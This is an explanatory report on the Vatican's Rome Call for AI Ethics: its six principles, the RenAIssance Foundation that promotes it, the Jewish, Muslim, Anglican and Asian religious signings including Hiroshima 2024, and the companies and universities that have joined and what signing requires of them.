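# The Rome Call for AI Ethics since 2020: new signatories and its spread among the world's religions

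## What is the Rome Call, and who has run it since 2021?

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a voluntary, legally non-binding pledge about how people should design and use artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican research body on the ethics of human life, issued it in Rome on 28 February 2020. Five people signed that day: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation. Universities, more companies and leaders of many religions have signed since, and a small Vatican foundation has been responsible for recruiting them since 2021.

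At the ceremony, Paglia read out an address by Pope Francis, and David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, attended. In that day's press release, now online as the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), Paglia said he wanted a movement that would draw in public institutions, charities and industry, and called the first signing "a starting point". He added that joining had consequences for a company "in terms of costs", but did not specify which costs.

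Fortune (2020) noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed, though all three belonged, with Microsoft and IBM, to the Partnership on AI, which had its own ethical principles. The magazine also said critics might find the Call vague, impractical and lacking any means of enforcement, as they had found similar charters.

### Three areas and six principles

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long. Most of it is prose in three parts, on ethics, education and rights, and the six principles come at the end.

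The part on ethics starts from the first two articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on equal dignity and non-discrimination, and applies them to algorithms. By its standard, new technology is true progress only if it includes everyone, aims at the good of humankind and of each person, and cares for the planet. The document's most concrete rule is probably that people must know when they are dealing with a machine.

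On education, the Rome Call proposes curricula that join the humanities to science and technology, lifelong learning for the elderly (who should keep access to offline services in the meantime), and AI tools that help disabled people learn and work. A software company could deliver very little of this alone.

The section on rights calls for new regulation, especially of technologies that put human rights at higher risk, such as facial recognition. Microsoft and IBM endorsed that request by signing. By contrast, Fortune reported that some critics accused the Partnership on AI of using its influence to weaken regulation.

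This part also contains the "duty of explanation", though the Rome Call says only that it would be essential "to consider some form of" this duty. Under it, people should be able to learn the criteria by which an algorithm decides, as well as its purpose and objectives. For example, a woman whose loan application was rejected by a program could find out that her short employment history counted against her, and whether the bank built the program to avoid defaults or to maximise interest. People less often ask about a program's purpose, though it is arguably more revealing than the criteria.

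The six principles are short enough to set out in full. The right-hand column puts each into everyday terms.

| Principle | The 2020 text, in brief | What it would mean for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | You can find out how the system reached its result |
| Inclusion | Developers must consider everyone's needs, so that all can benefit and develop | The service also works for people who are old, disabled or poor |
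| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly | Some person or firm answers for what the machine does |
| Impartiality | No creating bias, and no acting on it | Your race or sex does not count against you |
| Reliability | AI systems must be able to work reliably | The system gives consistent and accurate results |
| Security and privacy | AI systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | Intruders stay out, and your data stays where you agreed it should |

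Later restatements differ from the original mostly in being firmer. *The call*, on the RenAIssance Foundation's website, shortens the transparency principle to a rule that AI systems must be "understandable to all". A system that only its engineers understand might meet the 2020 wording but would fail this one. The original's definition of reliability is almost circular. *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026), from the international interfaith organisation Religions for Peace, defines it more specifically as consistent, accurate and trustworthy results.

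The 2020 text and the website differ most in what signatories promise. In the 2020 text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles, while on the website, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" them. A company could honour the 2020 wording by attending conferences, but the website's wording is a promise about the company's own products.

### Algorethics

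The Rome Call names its programme "algorethics", spelled "algor-ethics" in the 2020 text. The word's distinctive meaning is building ethical requirements into an algorithm from the start of its development, or "ethics by design". A few lines later, the Call uses it somewhat more loosely for the ethical use of AI in general, and in January 2023 Pope Francis took it to mean ethical reflection on the use of algorithms.

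The rule that people must know when they are dealing with a machine shows how algorethics would work. Suppose a phone company wants an automated assistant to answer its customers and accepts that it is wrong to deceive them about whom they are talking to. Without algorethics, the company makes the assistant as chatty and human as it can and discloses that it is software in a line of the terms of service. With algorethics, the company puts the requirement in the specification before anyone writes code. The assistant must identify itself as software in its first message, keep that label on the screen, and never deny being a machine when a customer asks. Testers then try to make it break the rule, and the company releases it only when they can't.

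In that example, a tester can see at once whether the assistant has complied. Impartiality is much harder to check, because a team must first choose a measure of bias, and reasonable measures can conflict. The Call contains no tests, thresholds or procedures for making such choices, so it leaves this harder part of algorethics to software developers.

### The RenAIssance Foundation

At the Call's first anniversary, in early 2021, the Academy said in a message published by FAO that it wanted "a new alliance between research, science and ethics". Its practical answer was the RenAIssance Foundation, which Pope Francis established on 12 April 2021 at Paglia's proposal. The name is a pun on AI that the Academy had used before. According to OFCS, an Italian news site, the February 2020 event was titled "RenAIssance: for a humanistic artificial intelligence". The public learned of the foundation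 only on 18 May, when ANSA's *Vatican sets up AI foundation* (2021) reported it from unnamed sources.

The Foundation's task is to spread the Call throughout the world, according to *Vatikan gründete Stiftung für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a report by the Austrian news agency APA. Paglia explained his reasons in the same report, warning against leaving AI in the sole control of corporations, security agencies and governments, and against a "dictatorship" of new technologies in which the owners of big data use it as they like.

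The RenAIssance Foundation is legally an "instrumental entity" of the Academy, which means that it exists to carry out the Academy's aims. It describes itself as a non-profit with "public canonical juridical personality", which in church law means that a church authority set it up and that it acts in the Church's name within its stated purposes. It has its seat at the Academy in Vatican City and appears in the city state's register of non-profit organisations. The aims it carries out are to promote ethical reflection on AI and other new technologies, to work with states, international bodies, universities and companies on spreading the Call, and to raise money for doing so, but not to supervise the signatories.

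While Paglia led the Academy, the Foundation's officers were Paglia, Paolo Benanti as scientific director and Andrea Ciucci as secretary general. Benanti is a Franciscan theologian who teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University and has advised Popes Francis and Leo XIV on AI. Ciucci, a priest, has worked for both bodies at once. Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* describes him helping to coordinate the 2024 signing in Japan while working at the Academy. The Foundation and the Academy share an address and staff, so in practice the Foundation looks more like the Academy's office for the Rome Call than a separate organisation.

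The Foundation asks for donations on its website but publishes no figures there for income or spending and names no donors. This matters more than it would for most small charities, because the Call's signatories include some of the richest companies in the world, and outsiders have no way to check whether any of them fund the Foundation.

### What the Foundation has done

The fullest account of its work is the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* for October 2022 to October 2023, much of which covers events. In October 2022 the Academy, IBM and the University of Notre Dame in Indiana held a summit for more than 130 people from 40 institutions, at which eight universities signed the Call. In January 2023 Jewish and Muslim leaders signed beside Paglia at the Vatican. The report also includes three promotional videos that Brad Smith of Microsoft shared on social media, though it dates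 them to May and June 2022, before the period it covers.

The Foundation also set up a study centre to produce original research and give the Call some standing in international debate. Its first paper, which Simona Bonini Baldini completed in April 2023, deals with the "digital shadow" of the migrant, meaning the role of AI and other new technologies in managing migration. For a second paper, the centre was arranging interviews with Germany's federal office for migration and refugees, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the Immigration Policy Lab. Migration was a sensible subject, since few people are in a weaker position than asylum seekers to demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision. The centre's output was small, however, with the first paper still awaiting publication at the time of the report and the second in progress.

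In the same report, the Foundation lists Benanti's appointment to the UN's advisory body on AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced the body of 38 experts on 26 October 2023. Its task was to assess AI's risks and opportunities and develop options for governing it internationally. The appointment gave one of the Call's main proponents the attention of governments, but the seat was Benanti's rather than the Foundation's, and it is hard to tell how much the Call had to do with it.

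The report covers in detail who attended and who signed, but it contains no financial accounts and nothing on what any signatory did differently afterwards. The Foundation's page on the Call offers only one report for download, labelled "2024 Mission Report", and none for 2025 or 2026. The Foundation has also posted news irregularly. The archive list beside De Persis's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), a notice of the Hiroshima signing, has no entries between July 2024 and June 2025.

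Activity picked up in 2026, with a new focus on universities. The Foundation signed a memorandum with the University for Peace, a UN-mandated institution with its main campus in Costa Rica. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026), the agreement took effect on 1 February 2026 for three years and covers postgraduate teaching, seminars, staff and student exchanges, and joint publications. Ciucci presented the agreement in Rome on 14 March and announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and dialogue between religions. The memorandum is a framework, and each programme needs a separate agreement.

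The University for Peace was also a partner in AI4Peace, a symposium on AI in conflict prevention and human rights that its organisers plan to hold every two years. The call for papers, in the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI4Peace 2026* (2026), restates algorethics as a research question, starting from the premise that AI systems are not ethically neutral because choices of design, data and objective have social consequences. *Official Call for Papers AI4Peace* (2026), from INSEIT, a learned society for information ethics, sets the rules of an ordinary academic conference, with 13 themes and double-blind review by at least two experts. The symposium took place on 20–22 September, and Ciucci conveyed a message from Pope Leo, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*. The Foundation advertised the event, but its official promoters were the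 University for Peace's Rome centre, the Academy and the Pontifical Lateran University.

### A new president and new statutes

Renzo Pegoraro succeeded Paglia as the Academy's president on 28 May 2025 and has continued its support for the Call. At a conference on AI and work that the Academy held with the consultancy Deloitte in May 2026, he argued that current debates gave the Call "very strong confirmation", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). Benanti was still the Foundation's scientific director that August, when its *Paolo Benanti to join UNESCO roundtable on plural intelligences and agentic AI* (2026) announced an online discussion in which the Rome Call was a partner.

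Pope Leo also signed new statutes for the Academy on 27 February 2026. They were published the next day, exactly six years after the signing of the Call. Otamendi (2026), in *Papal boost to the Pontifical Academy for Life*, identified the main change as a new class of "supporters" who help the Academy in its work. The governing council appoints them for three years at a time, once the Vatican's Secretariat of State has cleared them.

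The Holy See Press Office's *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026) does not mention artificial intelligence, the Rome Call or the RenAIssance Foundation. Its article on money names a different foundation, Vitae Mysterium. This probably matters less than it seems to. The previous statutes dated from 2016, five years before the RenAIssance Foundation existed, so it was not removed from them, and its legal existence rests on Francis's act of 2021 and its own statute. Neither the new president nor the new text has changed its formal role. But Leo could have added the Call to the Academy's permanent duties and did not. The statutes mostly give the Academy the duties of a bioethics institute with close ties to medicine, and how much it does about AI depends on the people who run it.

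For now they are doing a good deal, though other Vatican bodies also work on AI. In May 2026 Leo approved a commission on AI. The Academy is one of its seven member bodies, but the Foundation has no seat of its own. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, a Vatican department for social questions, coordinates the work for the first year, according to its *Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

The Academy has also acted on AI under its own name. On 30 October it held a dialogue with the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, as Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* reported. On 16 November, according to the RenAIssance Foundation, the Academy signed a memorandum on AI ethics with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a body of Islamic scholars and its partner in the interfaith signings. The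 Academy was signing agreements under its own name before Pegoraro became president. In May 2023, when the Foundation was already two years old, the Academy signed an earlier agreement with the Forum, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Pontifical Academy for Life Sign MoU* covered.

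## Which religious leaders have signed, and what did they sign?

The Foundation held its first major event at the Vatican on 10 January 2023, when a rabbi and a Muslim scholar signed the Rome Call beside Archbishop Paglia. Its partners, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, also helped organise the much larger signing in Hiroshima in July 2024.

### The Jewish and Muslim signatures

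Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz signed as a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, the country's official Orthodox authority. Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, the Forum's secretary general, signed for its president, Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who sent a video message. Abdallah bin Bayyah also chairs the United Arab Emirates' fatwa council, which issues opinions on Islamic law.

According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI Ethics* (2023), the press release for the day, Weisz began by approving of AI as a product of human wisdom, which comes from humanity's creation in God's image. He cited a Jewish blessing that thanks God for sharing his glory with "flesh and blood". But he thought human creativity needed moral guidance from its source, and that without it AI could endanger humanity's existence. Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023) reports that he illustrated this with the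 golem of Jewish folklore, a clay giant that people bring to life with a mystical text. In one account they make it to defend their community and it runs amok. He said every golem story ends with people having to destroy or dismantle the creature. But he concluded that people can accept the risks of an invention if there are adequate safeguards.

Abdallah bin Bayyah also started from the value of knowledge, quoting the Quranic prayer "My Lord, increase me in knowledge" and applying it to worldly as well as religious learning. But he set harm as the limit. He wanted laws and regulators to prevent harm to individuals and societies, and he wanted people to restrain their desire for wealth where "development" is only a pretext for hurting others. By the same rule, nobody should interfere with research that harms no one. His wording echoes a saying attributed to Muhammad that there should be neither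 harm nor the returning of harm. Islamic jurists treat this saying as a general maxim of law.

Both arguments would support almost any reasonable code of AI ethics, not just these six principles. The signing was also partly about relations between the religions. In Rome Reports' *Muslim, Jewish, and Christian leaders come to Rome* (2023), Rabbi David Rosen of the American Jewish Committee valued it for cementing friendships and mentioned that the Academy had tried once before to bring in both Jews and Muslims. His worries were more specific than those of the two signatories. He named armed drones, the public shaming of innocent people, and the manipulation of elections.

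### The joint declaration

Pope Francis received the delegation after the signing, and Microsoft, IBM and FAO then reaffirmed their commitment to the Call. A discussion followed among academics and public figures, including Hamza Yusuf, president of the Muslim Zaytuna College in California, and Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister. The organisers closed the event with a reading of a joint declaration, which the RenAIssance Foundation attributes to representatives of the three organising bodies.

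The declaration is firmer about regulation than the Call. The 2020 text asks only that new forms of regulation "be encouraged". Catholic News Service reported that the declaration calls voluntary regulation "insufficient for the pace and scale of technological progress" and demands international rules to enforce transparency and clear ethical principles. It prioritizes two of these principles: "Do no harm", especially to the most vulnerable, and "Leave no one behind", which it explains as equal access to the benefits of technology.

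It was slightly awkward to declare that voluntary commitments were not enough at the signing of a voluntary pledge. The two positions are compatible if the pledge is a stopgap until governments act, or a way to build support for government action. The declaration was the religious organisers' own, so Microsoft and IBM could reaffirm the Call that day without endorsing the declaration.

### The Archbishop of Canterbury

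Paglia closed the event by announcing that leaders of Eastern religions would sign in Japan in July 2023. That signing took place a year late. Before then, Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed at the Academy's headquarters on 30 April 2024.

Welby was more concerned than the earlier signatories with who would own the benefits of AI. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Anglican Signature of the Rome Call* (2024), he said AI's advances could not be "the sole property of its developers", or of any one part of the human race, and had to serve the climate and sustainable development. He based this on human dignity, saying that God created people "not for profit or productivity".

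Welby signed on behalf of the Church of England, one of more than 40 self-governing churches in the Anglican Communion. The Archbishop of Canterbury cannot commit the others, so the Foundation's title overstates the scope of his signature.

A smaller Christian body also joined that year. According to the Canadian Council of Churches' *Faith and Life Sciences Reference Group signs the Rome Call*, the group began studying AI in 2023, applied in 2024 once all its members had agreed, and became one of the first Canadian signatories. Here too, the group signed on its own behalf.

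### Hiroshima, July 2024

The Academy and the Forum discussed extending the Call to "all religions and human philosophies" when Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah and Paglia met in May 2024 to prepare the conference in Japan, according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace discusses preparations for conference on AI* (2024). The Emirati newspaper also described the conference as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 talks on governing AI that began in 2023. In their press release for the first day, the organisers wrote that they chose Hiroshima because no other city bears such witness to what destructive technology can do.

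Religions for Peace Japan, the Japanese branch of the international interfaith organisation, joined the Academy, the Forum and the Chief Rabbinate's commission as an organiser. More than 150 people from 13 countries attended. The first day, 9 July, was a conference. Benanti presented the Hiroshima Addendum, a short text on generative AI. The organisers' programme lists separate sessions for scientists, for executives of Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, and for governance specialists, followed by experts from the religions.

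The opening speeches were mostly hopeful. Yoshiharu Tomatsu, who chaired Religions for Peace Japan, said AI could either help or greatly undermine efforts to promote equality and mutual respect. Weisz said AI "strengthens our faith in God" by giving people new ways to explore creation, and spoke of its uses in medicine and education.

On 10 July the programme began with testimony from an atomic bomb survivor. Participants then walked to the Peace Memorial Park to lay wreaths, and the leaders signed the Rome Call there. They also held a moment's silence before the ruined dome that commemorates the bomb's 140,000 dead, according to AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024).

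The organisers counted sixteen new signatories and eleven religions but did not name any of the sixteen in their press release. AFP identified some by their office: the president of the World Fellowship of Buddhists, the secretary general of the Baha'i International Community and the leaders of several Shinto sects. Bhai Sahib Mohinder Singh, who chairs the Sikh organisation Guru Nanak Nishkam Sewak Jatha, said at the ceremony that the Call provided "a much-needed global moral check". He was probably a signatory too, since the programme included a short statement from one member of each religion.

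The Vatican's and the Japanese organisers' versions of the press release list different religions. The Vatican's gives Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and Bahá'í as examples of the "Eastern world". The version on the organisers' website refers to "religions in Asia including Japan", adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism, and leaves out Zoroastrianism. Both lists end with "many other", so they do not contradict each other, and the Japanese hosts had an obvious reason to mention Shinto. Together the lists name seven Asian religions, and Christianity, Judaism and Islam bring the total to ten, so at least one of the eleven religions appears in neither version.

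### The Hiroshima Appeal

On 10 July the organisers also presented a separate statement on war, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal* (2024). It begins with the atomic bomb as an earlier case of armed forces using the most advanced technology of their time. It then cites 56 ongoing conflicts, the most since the Second World War, and at least 90 countries involved in conflicts across borders.

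One of the Appeal's two claims about AI in weapons is that autonomous weapons, such as air and marine drones, are already attacking people on various battlefields without human judgment. The Appeal introduces this claim with "It is said that" and cites no cases. It does not distinguish a drone that steers itself to a target a soldier has chosen from one that chooses its own target, although only the second attacks without human judgment.

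The other claim is that there is "a real danger" of AI deciding on the use of nuclear weapons with no human involved. The Appeal offers no evidence for this either, though four months later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Appeal relies on the Golden Rule, "what you do not want done to yourself, do not do to others", as a teaching that many religions share. The signatories could not all have given the same religious reason for the Appeal. Weisz and Welby both invoked a God who created human beings, a reason that would not work for most Buddhists. The rule's negative wording is close to that in the Analects of Confucius, so it suited a signing in Asia. The rule explains why one should not bomb a city, but it is less useful for deciding how much autonomy a defensive weapon may have, and people who accept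 it still disagree about that.

The Appeal, addressed to governments and the United Nations, ends with three demands: an immediate end to all armed conflicts, the total abolition of nuclear weapons, and a worldwide commitment to use AI only for the good of humanity and never "to harm or destroy life". All three go well beyond the Rome Call, which is mostly about how people design and use AI systems and mentions international peace but not weapons. Taken literally, the third demand would rule out AI in any weapon, even one under close human control.

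It is not entirely clear who made these demands. The Appeal is written in the name of "all of us who came together", and the participants it lists include members of Japan's parliament and people from business, but the press release attributes it only to the four organising bodies. The Appeal is not part of the Rome Call, so a company can sign the Call without taking a position on nuclear disarmament. The organisers announced in advance that the Addendum would become "an integral part" of the Call but made no such announcement about the Appeal.

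### Does the Call represent most of humanity?

After the ceremony, the organisers claimed in a press release that the Call was "representative of most people on the planet". They reasoned that leaders of "all major religions" had now signed it, and that 85 percent of the world's people identify with a religious tradition, according to the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

The joint declaration of January 2023 put the percentage at about 80, and Rosen, in Religions for Peace's *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026), put it at just over 76. Both are large majorities, but the weak step is assuming that a religion's leaders sign on behalf of its members. If one mayor from each of the G20 countries signed a pledge on clean air, the pledge would not represent most of the world's population just because most people live in those countries. One would need to ask whom each mayor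 had the authority to speak for.

The answer varies a great deal between the Call's signatories.

| Tradition | Who signed | For whom the signatory can speak |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Archbishop Paglia, 2020 | The Academy, of which he was president |
| Jewish | Rabbi Weisz, 2023 | At most the Chief Rabbinate, an Orthodox body in Israel |
| Muslim | Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah for Abdallah bin Bayyah, 2023 | The Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace |
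| Anglican | Archbishop Welby, 2024 | The Church of England |
| Buddhist | President of the World Fellowship of Buddhists, 2024 | The Fellowship's member organisations |
| Shinto | Leaders of several sects, 2024 | Their own sects |
| Baha'i | Secretary general of the Baha'i International Community, 2024 | Baha'is worldwide |

The claim is strongest for the Baha'is, who have a single worldwide organisation but only a few million members. Islam and Hinduism, where it is weakest, have more than three billion followers between them, and neither has a central authority that could sign for all its members. The Catholic Church has such an authority, but the Academy's president signed the Call, not the pope.

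Some participants also claimed broader mandates than they had. Rabbi Ari Berman, the president of Yeshiva University in New York, wrote in an article quoted by the ethics blogger Currier that he had "the honor of representing the Jewish people" at Hiroshima. Most Jews had no say in whether he represented them, and many belong to Reform or Conservative congregations, which follow neither Yeshiva University nor the Chief Rabbinate.

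The Jewish and Muslim signatories are also close to particular governments. The Chief Rabbinate is an Israeli state institution, and the Forum has worked since 2014 under the patronage of the Emirates' foreign minister. A Muslim in Indonesia or Iran has little reason to regard the Forum's signature as their own, although these government ties do not make the signatories' support for the Call insincere.

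The announcements of the signings do not mention several of the largest religious bodies, including the World Council of Churches, the Orthodox patriarchates and Al-Azhar in Cairo, perhaps the most influential centre of Sunni learning. This does not mean they refused to sign, as the organisers may have invited only people they already knew. Ciucci told Religion News Service that it had not been easy to bring Muslim and Jewish representatives to the same table nine months into the war in Gaza. The organisers managed it by avoiding doctrine, because he said religions that tried to debate theology would "never get out of it alive".

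The signatures suggest that people from at least ten religious traditions found nothing in the six principles that their faith forbade. This is some evidence that the principles are not specifically Catholic or Western, as Francesca Rossi of IBM also argued to Religion News Service. It is weaker evidence that the signatories agree on anything difficult, because principles as general as fairness and reliability give them little to disagree about.

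### Signatures and agreements since Hiroshima

The most notable religious addition since then is the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya (I.M.A.M.), a Shia organisation in North America. Its signature partly fills a gap in Muslim representation, since Abdallah bin Bayyah is a Sunni scholar. I.M.A.M. says it joined on 20 January 2026. Nine days later, the RenAIssance Foundation listed it under civil society rather than religions.

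Of all the signatories, I.M.A.M. gave the most detailed religious case for the six principles, discussing each in light of the Quran and the teaching of Muhammad's family. For example, it treated transparency as a matter of truthfulness and based responsibility on the rule that anyone with power must answer for its use. Its commitments were more limited. It promised to contribute to ethical dialogue, support education and public awareness, and work with other institutions "within our capacity". A religious body that builds no AI probably can't offer much more, though I.M.A.M. could also have set rules for its own use of the technology.

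The Academy's closest religious partner is still the Abu Dhabi Forum. The two signed their first memorandum in May 2023, when Paglia visited Abdallah bin Bayyah in Abu Dhabi. Asharq Al-Awsat said it covered ethical issues in research and development. The partnership continued after the Academy changed presidents. Pegoraro and Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah met at the Vatican in June 2026 to discuss joint work on research, education and training leaders, according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican’s Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026). The memorandum of 16 November 2026 was specifically about AI ethics.

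The Forum is also strengthening its ties with Religions for Peace, the international body to which the Hiroshima event's Japanese host belongs. It will host the body's next World Assembly, a gathering of more than 1,000 religious leaders, in Abu Dhabi in 2027 (Religions for Peace, 2026).

Religions for Peace has taken up the six principles itself, reprinting them in a discussion paper on AI in armed conflict for its International Council, which met in Mauritius from 23 to 25 June 2026. The principles are an odd fit for that subject, since a targeting system could be reliable, secure and free of bias and still kill people without anyone's approval. Religions for Peace also used the paper to ask delegates what "meaningful human control" over lethal decisions should mean, which neither the Call nor the Hiroshima Appeal had settled. That month, two years after the Hiroshima Appeal, it still listed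 a shared multifaith position on AI weapons among its goals. Rosen, now one of its co-presidents, said of the movement's record in politics, "We have not been particularly good at marrying our wisdom to political action".

### The Christian and Jewish statement of October 2025

The Rome Call is easily confused with the Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, which Christian and Jewish leaders signed in Rome in October 2025. They signed it at a summit held by the American Security Foundation, which has no formal connection with the Call. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) dates the signing to 22 October and quotes the foundation's founder, Tyler Deaton, calling AI "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom", a concern that hardly features in the Call.

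Many of the signatories were American evangelicals, a group with little presence at the Vatican's events. Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* names Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Kristine Torjesen of BioLogos, an organisation that works on faith and science. The Jewish signatories included Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute and Rabbi David Bashevkin.

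They drew on the Rome Call, quoting its three requirements for true progress, but wrote five principles of their own: accuracy, transparency, privacy and security, human dignity, and the common good. They also asked for independent evaluation of AI systems. Unlike the Call, they said that nobody should develop superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until people agree that it is safe and controllable and the broader public wants it. A company could follow all six of the Call's principles and still break this statement by trying to build superintelligence before those conditions are met.

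Participants at a 2026 summit in Athens reaffirmed the statement, according to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*.

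## Which companies and universities joined, and what does signing require of them?

For the Rome Call's first four years, Microsoft and IBM were its only signatories among the technology giants. Cisco joined in April 2024, Qualcomm in June 2025 and Salesforce in October 2025. These three mostly sell the equipment and software through which other people use AI models, and none is best known for training them.

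### Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce

Chuck Robbins, Cisco's chief executive, signed in Rome on 24 April 2024 after a private meeting with Pope Francis. ABC News also reported the meeting in *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge*. Cisco makes networking equipment and security software. Benanti wanted the company to sign because AI depends on computing power and connections as well as data.

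In the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024), Robbins said the Call's principles matched Cisco's "core belief" that technology must rest on trust. He did not announce any change in what the company does. Cisco already had six AI principles, which it called "largely aligned" with the Call's. Inclusion is the only one of the Call's principles without a counterpart on Cisco's list, though Robbins spoke of powering "an inclusive future for all".

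Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, signed at the Academy on 13 June 2025. Qualcomm designs the Snapdragon chips that run many smartphones. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), Amon said the Call complemented the company's own Responsible AI Principles and reinforced its commitment to reliable and secure AI. He did not specifically promise to run AI on the phone itself, which can help with privacy because the user's data need not leave the device.

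Salesforce sells software that businesses use to keep track of their customers, and Agentforce, a product for building AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). Sabastian Niles, its president and chief legal officer, signed the Rome Call on 27 October 2025. In the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), Niles said that people and agents must work together "responsibly, transparently, and with purpose". Pegoraro said the signing was about "translating ethics into practice" and that companies like Salesforce were well placed to develop "concrete solutions", though the announcement does not mention any particular solution.

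All three companies presented signing as a continuation of what they were already doing. That may well be true, but it makes the Call's influence hard to detect, because a company that already meets the principles doesn't need to change anything.

### Who has not signed

The RenAIssance Foundation announced no further corporate signings on its home page between Salesforce's and 5 December 2026. None of its signing announcements names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so the developers of the most capable models appear not to have signed, unless the models that Microsoft and IBM, both signatories, build themselves are counted among them.

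These developers do engage with religious leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI met religious groups in 2026 at a roundtable called the "Faith-AI Covenant", which has no stated link to the Rome Call. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reported that advocates of AI regulation were sceptical of the roundtable, and that religious and ethics leaders had helped with the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its chatbot. Experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attended a conference on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, the popes' summer residence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The Foundation has not announced whether it asked any of them to sign.

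Their absence matters most for transparency, because a signatory that rents a language model from another company can label the model's output but probably can't explain how the model produced it.

Smaller organisations have kept joining. Cisco's account lists the healthcare providers Providence and Somos, the consumer group Euroconsumers and the machine learning firm ML cube. Between October 2025 and January 2026 the RenAIssance Foundation added several civil society bodies, including the Ursuline Academy of Dallas and the Roya Institute for Global Justice. Most of these bodies use AI rather than build it, but a hospital group could still put some pressure on developers by refusing to buy a system it couldn't explain.

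### The universities

Eight universities signed at the Notre Dame summit of 26–27 October 2022: Notre Dame, the University of Florida, the University of Navarra in Spain, the University of Johannesburg, Chuo University in Japan, SWPS University in Poland, the Catholic University of Croatia and Schiller International University. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* counts 36 universities at the event, while the RenAIssance Foundation counts 28, perhaps because it leaves out the eight that signed.

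Participants discussed a shared catalogue of courses, pooled resources, and incentives for staff to research AI ethics. They also considered asking accrediting bodies, which set standards for degrees, to include AI ethics in required curricula. This could have had the widest effect, since it would have reached universities that never signed. The lab reported all of these as suggestions, not decisions.

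A group of Latin American deans signed at the Vatican on 21 September 2023, when they met Pope Francis. The Foundation's report describes the signing but does not name their universities, so it is unclear whether the deans signed for their institutions or only for themselves.

### The conditions for joining

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* says that a candidate organisation should be large and credible enough to give AI ethics "a decisive acceleration" in fields such as health or education, and should already have shown its commitment through concrete actions. It must not have adopted policies or taken actions that are incompatible with the principles. The Foundation seems to apply the first criterion loosely, since it has accepted a school in Dallas.

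An organisation that joins must then do four things:

- make concrete commitments to apply the principles
- promote the principles in its own field and involve partners who might also sign
- report on what it has done, in a transparent and accountable way
- give the Call visibility

In return, the signatory joins a network of like-minded organisations and gets its name on the website. Two of the four duties are largely publicity for the Call. The duty to report could be the most demanding, but the conditions do not specify who receives the report, how often it is due or whether the public may read it, so a private letter every few years might be enough. The rule against incompatible policies applies to candidates, and the Foundation does not explain what happens if a signatory adopts such a policy later.

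Representatives of the RenAIssance Foundation have differed on how strong the promise is. In 2020, according to the Foundation, Paglia said that endorsing the Call entailed an "industrial commitment" in how companies develop and distribute their products. The press releases for Cisco and Qualcomm repeat the website's firmer promise to follow the principles. But Benanti told Cisco that the Call "is not about evaluation or compliance" and is a voluntary "offer of value". These statements can all be true, since a company can make a serious promise that nobody checks, but they give signatories little guidance on what would count as breaking it.

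The Foundation has not announced any audits or expulsions of signatories. Signatories are supposed to report their progress, but the Foundation's announcements and its 2022–23 report include no such reports. Signatories may have reported privately, but then outsiders can't use the reports to judge them.

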